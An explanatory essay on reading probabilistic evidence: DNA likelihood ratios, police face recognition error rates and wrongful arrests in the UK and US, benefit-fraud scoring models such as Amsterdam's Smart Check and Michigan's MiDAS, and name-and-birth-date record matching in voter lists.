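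Even then, a person can leave DNA without having committed the crime, a growing concern because laboratories can now detect the tiny traces people leave by touch. Schmidt's *Touch-Transfer DNA Remains Misunderstood and Still Poses High Risk of Wrongful Conviction* cites 2015 research on the increased chance of finding DNA from people who had nothing to do with the crime. If there is a 10% chance that the source left his DNA innocently, a suspect who is 99.9% likely to be the source is only about 90% likely to be guilty.

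### From DNA to a software score

A face score is usually too weak for these philosophical questions to matter. For a hit from a pool of 10 million with 50% coverage, reaching Roth's 99.9% would require a likelihood ratio of about 20 billion, and even the 95% threshold for the arrest would require 380 million. The test on 100,000 pairs in the earlier example could support a ratio of only 30,000. Face scores do no better on Smith's test, because a large search that does not include the right person should be expected to return a look-alike.

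DNA evidence now often depends on software. When a sample contains several people's DNA, programs estimate a likelihood ratio for each suspect. Stiffelman, a lawyer, argues that these results differ from traditional DNA matches and can persuade juries to convict without proof beyond reasonable doubt. The defence may also struggle to examine them. Criminal Legal News describes a New Jersey case in which the program TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to a ski mask and two handguns, and his lawyers had to fight for access to its source code. A defendant who cannot find out how the program reached its number loses much of the advantage that a DNA test gave him over the prisoner in the yard.

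Scores that predict wrongdoing can be even closer to bare statistics. Enoch and Fisher distinguish trace evidence, which an act leaves behind, from predictive evidence, which exists whether or not the act takes place. A fraud score may combine trace evidence, such as an altered invoice, with predictive evidence, such as the claimant's occupation and neighbourhood, which would be the same if the claim were honest. The predictive part of the score resembles the gatecrasher statistic, and it gives nobody a reason to behave honestly. A total of 0.98 does not show how large that part is, so before freezing an account for a month, a reviewer should find out what the score would be without the facts that were already true of the customer before the suspicious claim.

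## Face recognition searches by police

Police use face recognition in two main ways. In live scanning, cameras in a public place film everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In a retrospective search, a detective has one image of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera, and the software compares it with millions of photographs, usually from earlier arrests. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that police scanned 4.6 million faces live in England and Wales in 2024 and ran 252,798 retrospective searches.

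Reported error rates differ widely between live face recognition and searches from camera stills. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) reported that 2,067 of its 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) reports that in Detroit, where detectives searched from stills, the police chief estimated that the software picked the wrong person 96% of the time. Both figures can be accurate because the tasks are different.

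### What the London figures measure

The Met's result can be stated in two ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 10 out of about 3.3 million | 0.0003% |
| False alerts per alert | 10 out of 2,077 | 0.5% |

POST reports that 0.0003% of scanned faces set off a false alert. With 10 false alerts, that implies about 3.3 million faces were scanned. This rate matters to someone deciding whether to walk past the camera. An officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts that are false, which was 0.5% and depends on how many wanted people walk past. In London, about one face in 1,600 set off a correct alert. If the Met scanned the same number of faces in places where wanted people were a hundredth as common, the same software would produce about 21 correct alerts and 10 false ones. A third of the alerts would then be wrong, although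 the false alert rate per face would still be 0.0003%.

The two measures caused a public argument in 2019, when Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex reviewed six of the Met's early trials. They could confirm only 8 of 42 alerts (19%) as correct, though not all of the other 34 were proven mistakes. Of the 42 alerts, officers rejected 16 at the screen and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, and 14 of them were the wrong person. The Met preferred to divide its errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

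The Met's 0.1% looked so much better than the reviewers' figure because it used a different denominator, but that can't explain the rise from 19% to 99.5%, since both are percentages of alerts. POST cites tests from 2023 that found accuracy had improved substantially over earlier years. The watchlists and camera sites also changed, so these figures can't show how much of the gain came from the software.

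The 99.5% also leaves out wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert, and a higher threshold would add to their number.

### Why the figures do not carry over to retrospective searches

Suppose a watchlist has 10,000 faces. The UK's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, so searching it takes 1,900 times as many comparisons as searching the watchlist. If each comparison had the same chance of a false match, the Met's false match rate of 0.0003% per face would become about 0.6% per search.

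Retrospective searches have other disadvantages. The image is often a blurred still. Detectives usually want several candidates to look into, so they set a lower threshold or none at all.

Live and retrospective searches differ most in what happens after the hit. An officer who gets a live alert can ask the person for identification within minutes, which gives the police an independent check on whether the alert was correct. A retrospective search produces a name, perhaps of someone hundreds of miles away, and the culprit is not there for comparison. Even the quick check can burden the person stopped. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false alert while he proved who he was. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that he brought a legal case against the Met.

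### False hits by ethnic group

The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that searches the Police National Database. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that, at one setting, searches for people absent from the database had a false positive identification rate of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

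The table gives the probability that a single hit is right at such rates, calculated with the single-hit formula. The calculation assumes that the search finds 90% of people who are in the database, whatever their ethnic group.

| Person in the image | False positive identification rate | 5% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 99% | 99.95% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 54% | 95% |
| Black | 5.5% | 45% | 94% |

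When coverage is high, all three hits are good leads. When it is low, a hit for a white suspect is still almost certainly right, while a hit for a Black suspect is more likely wrong than right. The screen may look the same in both cases, so a reviewer who has found hits for white suspects reliable will trust the other hits too much.

Averages over a whole ethnic group hide differences within it. POST reports a rate of 9.9% for Black women at one threshold, and Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings Black women were almost 100 times as likely as white women to be falsely matched. The make-up of the database probably does not explain gaps this large. If most of the photographs show white people, a white suspect has the most look-alikes of the same ethnic group, which should narrow the gap.

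The results apply only to the product in the police database, a version from 2020. Its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Met uses different software. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reports that tests of it found no difference between demographic groups in retrospective searches, and no statistically significant difference in some live settings. But newer products are not necessarily fairer, since Geradts's tests found large gaps between groups in several current systems.

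### The threshold that police chiefs raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in the database software in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report, from internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.

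According to the council's documents, the higher threshold "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said trained officers carefully review every result before anyone acts on it. Fussey, who had previously served as an independent reviewer of the Met's use of the technology, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that false matches waste police time.

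How much the forces lost depends on how many of the missing hits were correct, which cannot be calculated from the two percentages alone. The earlier formula for estimating coverage from hit rates gives a range. If 5% of searches for absent people returned a false candidate at the lower threshold, the search was finding the right person 54% of the time. At the higher threshold it could find the right person at most 14% of the time, so police would have lost about three quarters of their correct leads. If 40% of searches for absent people returned a false candidate at the lower threshold, the search was finding the right person only 27% of the time, and about half of the searches that returned anyone returned only wrong people.

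The laboratory's figures are closer to the first case. This favours the police only if detectives use a similar setting and images of similar quality. The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold is in use. Even if most of the lost leads were correct, the lower threshold put most of the extra risk on women, young people and ethnic minorities. The police could have asked officers for stronger corroboration in searches with a high false positive rate, but that would have required telling officers about the rates.

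The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, did not know about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointed not to have heard earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests says the software has settings at which it searches accurately, with no significant variation between demographic groups. The settings police choose will therefore matter as much as the purchase. The Home Office planned further tests for early 2026 and expected to start using the software that year.

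### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, outside her home in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of a series of bank frauds. She says she had never been to North Dakota.

The thief had shown a fake ID at the bank. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the ID's photograph through their own face recognition software. The software matched it to a photograph of Lipps from social media, according to her later lawsuit, which ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the surveillance pictures. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the chief explained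 the mistake in March 2026 and pointed out that the person pictured on a fake ID may not be the person using it.

The failure therefore began with the trace. Coverage can't be higher than the probability that the trace shows the culprit. Even if the ID carried Lipps's own picture, the woman at the counter could have been someone else. If the detectives had been 90% sure that the photograph showed Lipps, and thieves put their own faces on half of such IDs, the probability that she was the thief would have been 45%, before anyone considered where she lived.

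The investigators could also have ruled her out easily. The lawsuit says her build, facial features and tattoos did not match those of the woman in the video. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve after she and her lawyer produced the records. By then she had spent about six months in jail, part of it while Tennessee resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case.

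West Fargo's police had the same hit, but they treated it as a lead and decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. So the arrest depended not only on the software's output but also on a detective in the neighboring city treating it as an identification.

Lipps sued Fargo and one of its detectives in September 2026. Her lawyer said the authorities had never formally cleared her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). The city denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, 2026, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*).

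### The Jacksonville cases

Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his 2024 arrest on a charge that prosecutors later dropped. This account comes from his side, in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen with a phone. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran pictures taken this way through face recognition software and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features", without saying how many other candidates the search had returned. The statewide system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

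Police then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been working that night but had not watched the whole encounter. She was "100%" sure that the man was Dillon. Her identification was dependent confirmation, because the search had already picked Dillon for his resemblance to the culprit. But she had also told police that the culprit was a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lived 300 miles away. A search of number-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county over three days. According to the complaint, the officer left both facts out of his application for an arrest warrant.

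The table weighs this evidence in order, starting from a hit with a 45% chance of being right, which is high for a picture of a screen. The other probabilities are invented.

| Evidence | If Dillon did it | If another man did it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that Dillon did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager picks him | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 51% |
| Culprit is a regular customer | 1% | 30% | 0.033 | 3.3% |
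| Cameras did not record his vehicles | 40% | 100% | 0.4 | 1.3% |

The complaint argues that no reasonable judge would have approved the warrant after seeing these and the other omitted facts together. The camera search alone is fairly weak evidence, since he could have come in another car or not been picked up by the cameras. The information about the regular customer is more damaging, and police had it a month before they ran the face search.

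A man in Jacksonville bought a car in a supermarket car park and later learned that it was stolen. Investigators searched with surveillance images and got the name of Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. His wife says officers told her it was an "85% match". The buyer, who had met the seller face to face, then picked Richardson from a photo line-up, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home and job*. Time cards later showed that Richardson had been at work nearly 400 miles away.

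The buyer's choice looks like much better evidence than the manager's, but it has the same weakness. One call to Richardson's employer could have settled the matter. Instead, he spent 83 days in jail in two states before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Common Dreams reports that the sheriff's office responded that the software is "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators".

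Another Jacksonville deputy arrested an innocent father of two while investigating online child solicitation. Webster-Bass (2026) found in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* that the deputy had relied on face recognition instead of investigating fully. Prosecutors did not add the deputy to their list of officers with doubtful credibility because the list generally covers dishonesty, not mistakes.

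A single hit can also be mistaken for several pieces of evidence. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national mailing list. A recipient ran it through face recognition software and replied with the name Kimberlee Williams, a woman who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. All three obtained warrants, and she spent six months in jail. A detective in the second county might reasonably have thought that another force had already gathered evidence against her, but all three cases rested on the same search.

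### Why a list of errors gives no error rate

The ACLU's complaint counts 15 publicly known cases in which American police wrongly arrested someone after a false face match. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many arrests followed face searches, and no national count exists. Fifteen errors in 1,000 such arrests would be a rate of 1.5%, while 15 in 100,000 would be 0.015%.

The count of 15 is also incomplete. A wrongly arrested person may never learn that police used the software. Williams's warrant applications, for example, did not mention it. An innocent person without a good alibi may plead guilty or lose at trial, and the case will then count as a success for the technology. If only one error in ten becomes public, the true error rate is ten times the rate calculated from public cases.

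The same selection affects the patterns within the list. Many of the known victims lived hundreds of miles from the crime, but distant suspects may not make up most of the errors, because people who were far away can prove it, while an innocent man who lives nearby may have only his word. More than half of the known cases involved a misleading photo line-up, but that does not measure how often line-ups mislead, because nobody has counted the line-ups that followed correct hits.

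Most of the people on the list are Black. This fits the results of the controlled laboratory tests, which are better evidence on whether the software is biased. The list alone could not show bias, since police may also search for Black suspects more often.

According to Wilding and Boffey, British police searched the national database more than half a million times between 2018 and 2024, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from such searches. That is reassuring only if forces recognise and report their mistakes. POST links face recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

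### Evidence on crimes solved

The benefits of correct identifications also need to be counted, but there is little evidence on them. The Met's use of face recognition led to 962 arrests in 2024–25, with only ten false alerts. But an arrest may not lead to a conviction, and many people on a watchlist are already wanted for a known offence, so finding them does not solve a new crime. The figures also do not show how many of those arrested would soon have been caught without face recognition.

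Wilding and Boffey report that, in Home Office tests of retrospective searches, a 2021 update to the database software returned seven times as many correct matches. This figure does not measure how many investigations end with the right person convicted.

The broadest evidence comes from Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024), who compared American cities over time in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*. They found that adopting the technology was associated with lower rates of homicide and other violent felonies. The study gives some support to the police case, but it doesn't show how much of the fall the software caused, because cities that buy it may also hire more detectives or change their tactics.

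A better test would be simple to design. A police force could run the search in every eligible case but release the results for only a random half, then compare how many cases in each half ended in a conviction and how many people were wrongly arrested. Withholding a lead in a murder case would be hard to defend, but the test could be limited to thefts, many of which police already leave uninvestigated.

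### The rules in late 2026

No federal law in the United States deals specifically with police face recognition. Most departments that use it have a "lead only" policy, under which a hit justifies further inquiry but not an arrest. The Jacksonville Beach police had such a policy when they sought Dillon's arrest. Their order describes results as "strictly investigative leads" and forbids officers to act solely on them. But it does not specify what further evidence is enough, so an officer could comply with its wording by adding a line-up. On the figures above, the line-up in Dillon's case added almost no evidence to the match.

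Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 over his wrongful arrest in 2020 and agreed that its officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. Indiana has a similar rule in state law. According to the ACLU, at least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, ban police use of face recognition, and states including Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it.

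Jones groups the state restrictions into those that require probable cause, those that limit searches to serious crimes, and those that require meaningful human review. She proposes also requiring police to get a warrant before running a search. A warrant requirement would reduce the number of searches and could reserve the technology for the cases where it matters most. It would not make any hit more reliable, because a judge who approves a search beforehand cannot know whether it will return the right person.

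After the Lipps case, Fargo barred its detectives from using West Fargo's software and required them to go through a state or federal intelligence centre instead, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). The chief also expects supervisors to suggest further checks before a case goes to prosecutors, which addresses the ignored alibi more directly than changing the software does.

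Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, nobody may act on an identification from a remote face recognition system until at least two people with suitable training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

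A second reviewer, like a second fingerprint examiner, should catch careless mistakes but will help much less with close look-alikes. Neither reviewer would notice an alibi unless asked to look for one. In Dillon's case, an officer and a witness both thought the picture showed him. The EU rule would protect people better if one of the two reviewers had to check something other than the face.

Britain has no law written specifically for police face recognition. Forces rely on common law, general legislation and guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. A government consultation on a dedicated legal framework closed in February 2026. In January, the government had already announced 40 more vans for live scanning, aiming to extend the technology to every regional force in England and Wales.

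## Fraud detection in large populations

Unlike a police search for one person, fraud detection can find many true cases, so finding one fraud does not make the next flag less believable. The pool also contains every fraudulent claim, so coverage is not a concern.

Fraud detection is harder in other ways. Nobody knows the base rate of fraud beforehand, and it can change when fraudsters learn what triggers a flag. There is also no trace to compare the claims with, so a fraud model relies on records of past investigations, and investigators learn the truth only about the people they investigate.

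### Where to set the cut-off

Most fraud models score each claim and sort the claims from highest to lowest. Managers choose a cut-off, and staff review the claims above it.

Suppose a model scores 100,000 claims. At a strict cut-off, it flags 30% of fraudulent claims and 0.1% of honest ones; at a middle cut-off, 60% and 1%; and at a loose cut-off, 90% and 10%. The table shows the results in a high-fraud population, where 5% of claims are fraudulent, and a low-fraud one, where 0.5% are.

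| Cut-off | High fraud: frauds and honest claims flagged | Precision | Low fraud: frauds and honest claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,500 and 95 | 94% | 150 and 100 | 60% |
| Middle | 3,000 and 950 | 76% | 300 and 995 | 23% |
| Loose | 4,500 and 9,500 | 32% | 450 and 9,950 | 4% |

The model separates fraudulent from honest claims equally well in both populations. But a manager who tested it in the high-fraud population and chose the middle cut-off for its 76% precision would get only 23% precision in the low-fraud one. The strict cut-off would raise that to 60% but miss half of the frauds that the middle one finds.

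Overall precision can hide how few of the flags added by a looser cut-off are right. In the low-fraud population, moving from the middle to the loose cut-off finds 150 more frauds but also flags 8,955 more honest claims, so fewer than 2% of the extra flags are right. A manager weighing the costs of each kind of mistake should use that figure, rather than the overall precision of 4%, to decide whether to loosen the cut-off.

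The cut-off often depends on how many staff are available. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions scores every housing benefit claim each month and marks the top 400,000 for review, according to its *Appendix A* (2021), a guide for the local councils that run the benefit. With a fixed number like this, precision can change over time. If councils correct many of the worst claims one year, the next year's 400,000 will reach further down the list.

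### Learning from past investigations

Imagine two districts, north and south, each with 10,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent. Investigators distrust the north, so they check 1,000 claims there and only 100 in the south. They find 20 frauds in the north and two in the south. If a developer trains a model on these records and treats every unchecked claim as honest, fraud will look ten times as common in the north. The model will give northern claims higher fraud scores, investigators will check even more of them, and the next year's records will seem to confirm the pattern.

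Training only on the checked claims would solve the problem here, because 2% of those in each district were fraudulent. This works only because the investigators picked claims at random within each district. Real investigators follow tips and hunches, so the claims they check usually contain more fraud than the rest, and a model trained on them will overestimate fraud everywhere.

Amsterdam designed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications worth investigating. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the model's training cases were labeled "investigation worthy". The city normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

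Smart Check sent an application to investigators if it scored above 0.56. Suppose that in the training data, where half of the cases deserved investigation, a case scoring 0.56 had a 56% chance of deserving it. The prior odds there were 1 to 1 and the posterior odds 1.27 to 1, so the likelihood ratio was 1.27. If only 7% of applications deserve investigation, the prior odds are 7 to 93, and the same score gives a probability of about 9%.

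The city used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The number of investigations rose, but the chance of finding an application that deserved investigation barely changed. Lighthouse Reports blames a cut-off that was too low, which the city could easily have raised.

Bias between groups was harder to fix. In an earlier test, the model had wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens. The city reweighted the training cases to correct this, but in the pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often instead. The city shelved the project that November. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam nevertheless calls the pilot's results positive on the chosen measures, and attributes the decision to concerns in the city council.

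The original model's results also depend heavily on the labels. Of the people who did not deserve investigation, it flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% of Dutch ones. But its flags were wrong less often for non-Dutch applicants (33.3%) than for Dutch ones (39.6%), which might suggest that it favoured foreigners. Both results are possible because the labels marked about 60% of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, and only 47% of Dutch ones. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, that would explain some of the difference in the labels.

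Investigations can produce wrong labels in other ways. Under the department's guidance on housing benefit, a council may count a review as successful if the claimant doesn't answer its requests for information and the council then ends the claim. Some of these claimants will have had something to hide, but others will have been ill or missed the letter. A model trained on these outcomes learns partly to predict who won't answer letters.

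### What random audits add

Investigators can estimate how much fraud a model misses by checking a random sample of the claims it did not flag. Suppose an insurer's model flags 1,000 of 100,000 claims, and investigators confirm fraud in 400 of the flagged claims, so its precision is 40%. They then investigate 1,000 of the other 99,000 claims, chosen at random, and find five frauds. That suggests the model missed about 495 frauds in all, so it found 400 of about 895, or 45%.

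Five frauds are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 1,160 missed frauds, so the model found somewhere between 26% and 71% of all frauds. The insurer could get a more precise estimate by auditing more claims with middling scores, where missed fraud is more likely, and giving each of them less weight in the total. It can also add the audited claims to its training data, weighting each by the number of unflagged claims it represents.

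Britain's Department for Work and Pensions audits a random sample of benefit claims every year. For 2024–25 it picked about 12,900 claims, or 0.05% of the total, and asked claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. The department's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) put the following year's share of incorrect claims at 24% for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and 18% for housing benefit. "Incorrect" covers underpayments and honest mistakes as well as fraud.

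Base rates like these let us estimate how much a flag raises the chance that a claim is wrong. In a pilot of the housing benefit scores, 64% of the high-risk claims that councils reviewed were wrong. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that the share fell to 37%, 34% and 37% in the first three years of full use. More than 200,000 people faced reviews of claims that were correct.

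These reports contain no audit figure for those years, but the 2024–25 audit found 20 in 100 housing benefit claims incorrect. At that base rate, 36% precision corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, compared with about 7 in the pilot. The flags were weak evidence but useful for choosing which files to read, since each pound spent on reviews in 2021–22 saved £2.71. They would have been a very poor basis for accusing anyone, because the score predicts a change in the amount of benefit, not fraud.

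A comparison with an audit is fair only if both use the same definition of an error. In 2024–25, the department reviewed Universal Credit claims that showed signs of risk and found 20% of them incorrect. Its random audit found 24% incorrect, so at face value targeting appears to have done worse than random selection. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports the department's explanation that the audit counts errors down to 10p, while the targeted reviews look for large ones.

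That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how well the targeting works. By March 2025 the reviews had saved an estimated £581 million and cost about £358 million. Reviews of random claims would also have saved some money, and only an audit that applied the same definition could show how much less.

### Bad rules and low base rates

A low base rate produces false flags even when every rule in a system is sensible. Other false flags come from a bad rule or bad data, and would occur at any base rate.

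Michigan's unemployment agency had the second problem. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties, often without any human involvement. Staff later reviewed 62,784 findings that people had not appealed. The results come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

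| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often give an error rate of 93% for the computer's decisions. The Associated Press (2017) reported that figure in January. It came from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), traced 72% of the reversals to a single practice. The agency averaged the wages an employer reported for a quarter over every week of that quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging gives her $462 in every week, including the seven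 in which she truthfully reported no wages, so she appears to have lied.

Raising the cut-off would not have helped her, because the more she earned before losing her job, the guiltier she would have looked. A human check would not have helped either if the reviewer applied the same rule. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed the practice.

The agency also confused overpayment with fraud. In most of the reversals across the whole review, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. So the 85% is the share of fraud findings that were reversed, and many of the payments were still wrong.

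In 2025, an engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that 40% of phone calls to the US Social Security Administration to change bank details came from fraudsters. The agency had actually found that 40% of bank-detail fraud was associated with phone calls. The engineer had transposed the conditional, as the prosecutor did in the Doheny case. The mistake mattered mainly because the base rate of fraud was low. If 400 of 1,000 frauds arrive by phone among a million honest calls, 40% of the fraud comes by phone, but only 0.04% of the calls are fraudulent.

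That April, the agency began running fraud checks on benefit claims made by phone, holding many for three days. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) reports from internal documents that the software flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims, and that only two had a high probability of fraud. Retirement claim processing slowed by 25%. Nobody had audited the unflagged claims, so the checks may have missed some fraud. But the agency was delaying tens of thousands of people to find two probable frauds, and it dropped the hold in May.

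The Social Security Administration's separate checks on changes to bank details flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers in a month. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who saw it as a strong sign of fraud that up to 72% of the people flagged did not resubmit their requests. But honest people also give up, especially if they would have to make a long trip to an office. If 95% of fraudsters and 60% of honest callers would give up, giving up has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 in favor of fraud.

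Reading a sample of false flags is the easiest way to tell the two problems apart. If most share a cause, such as an averaged wage, someone needs to correct the rule. If they have little in common, the agency probably needs a higher cut-off or better evidence.

### A model that beat its control group

The best evidence for a benefit-fraud model comes from the same British department. Universal Credit applicants can request an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since May 2022, a machine learning model has scored these requests and sent the riskiest to caseworkers, who decide whether to pay. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), caseworkers found fraud in high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as in a control sample.

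This test is better designed than most. The department mixes some randomly chosen low-risk requests into the caseworkers' files. Caseworkers do not see the score or learn that the model sent the request, so a high score cannot influence the decision later used to test it.

The ratio of 2.9 is puzzling because the control sample contains equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests. Even if no low-risk request were fraudulent, fraud would be half as common in this sample as among high-risk requests, so an unweighted comparison could hardly give a ratio above 2. The department presumably weighted the two halves to match their shares of all requests, but it does not say so. The ratio also leaves the precision unknown, since it could mean 29% against 10% or 2.9% against 1%.

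When caseworkers approved a request the model had flagged as high-risk, the payment typically arrived only one day later than an unflagged one, but some groups faced these delays more often. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were correct only 58% as often. It flagged foreign nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals. A flag was about as likely to be correct for either group, but an honest foreign national was more likely to be flagged than an honest UK national. The department said it would retrain the model.

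The Department for Work and Pensions saved little by using a model to detect fraud in requests for advances. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that caseworkers rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone, and it does not know what the model cost. Schofield (2026), the department's top official, told MPs in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* that the department has no formal random programme for measuring exactly how many requests are fraudulent. The model finds fraud more efficiently than chance, but without such a programme nobody can say what share of the fraud it catches.

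A minister said in an October 2026 answer that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Its use of the advances model is consistent with that statement if a caseworker's review does not count as a fraud investigation.

### Matching people by name and birth date

Many fraud checks start by comparing two lists, such as benefit claimants and registered deaths. A wrong match can make an honest person look suspicious before any scoring begins. Untidy data can also hide true matches. The National Audit Office saw that staff at one British benefits office could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to link records of the same claimant.

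The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. For each field, such as the surname, let m be the probability that two records agree if they belong to the same person, and u the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. Typing errors and name changes keep m below 1. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of m/u, and disagreement has a ratio of (1−m)/(1−u). Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each field contributes a weight:

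weight if the field agrees = log₁₀(m/u)

weight if it disagrees = log₁₀((1−m)/(1−u))

The values below are invented but realistic.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +2.98 | −1.30 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +1.95 | −1.00 |
| Birth date | 0.96 | 0.00005 | +4.28 | −1.40 |
| Middle initial | 0.95 | 0.08 | +1.07 | −1.26 |

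Two records that agree on surname, first name and birth date have a total weight of 9.2, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 billion. But comparing two lists of 5 million voters involves 25 trillion pairs. If 100,000 people are on both lists, the prior odds that any one pair is the same person are 1 to 250 million. The three agreements raise those odds to 6.6 to 1, a probability of 87%. If the middle initials also agree, the probability rises to 98.7%, and if they differ, it drops to 26%.

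Fellegi and Sunter used two cut-offs. The computer links pairs above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a person examines those in between.

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent within each kind of pair. Names break this assumption because first names go in and out of fashion and tend to occur with particular surnames. Common names also need their own values of u. If 1 person in 100 has the surname and 1 in 50 has the first name, a pair that agrees on both names and the birth date has only about a 25% probability of being a match in this example.

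### Legitimate votes at risk from double-voter matching

Voter lists contain many such coincidences. Two hundred voters who share a full name and a birth year form 19,900 pairs, and about 55 of those pairs will also share a birthday.

In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 US presidential election. An audit suggested that the true rate might be lower, because electronic records of who voted contain small errors. Such errors matter a lot when real cases are rare. If 100,000 voters still have an old registration in another state, and poll workers mistakenly record a vote for 1 in 1,000 of those registrations, about 100 people will appear to have voted twice even if nobody did.

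Goel and colleagues also examined a strategy for preventing double votes in states that shared Social Security number data through a matching programme. When two registrations had the same name and birth date, officials would delete the older one. The researchers calculated that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

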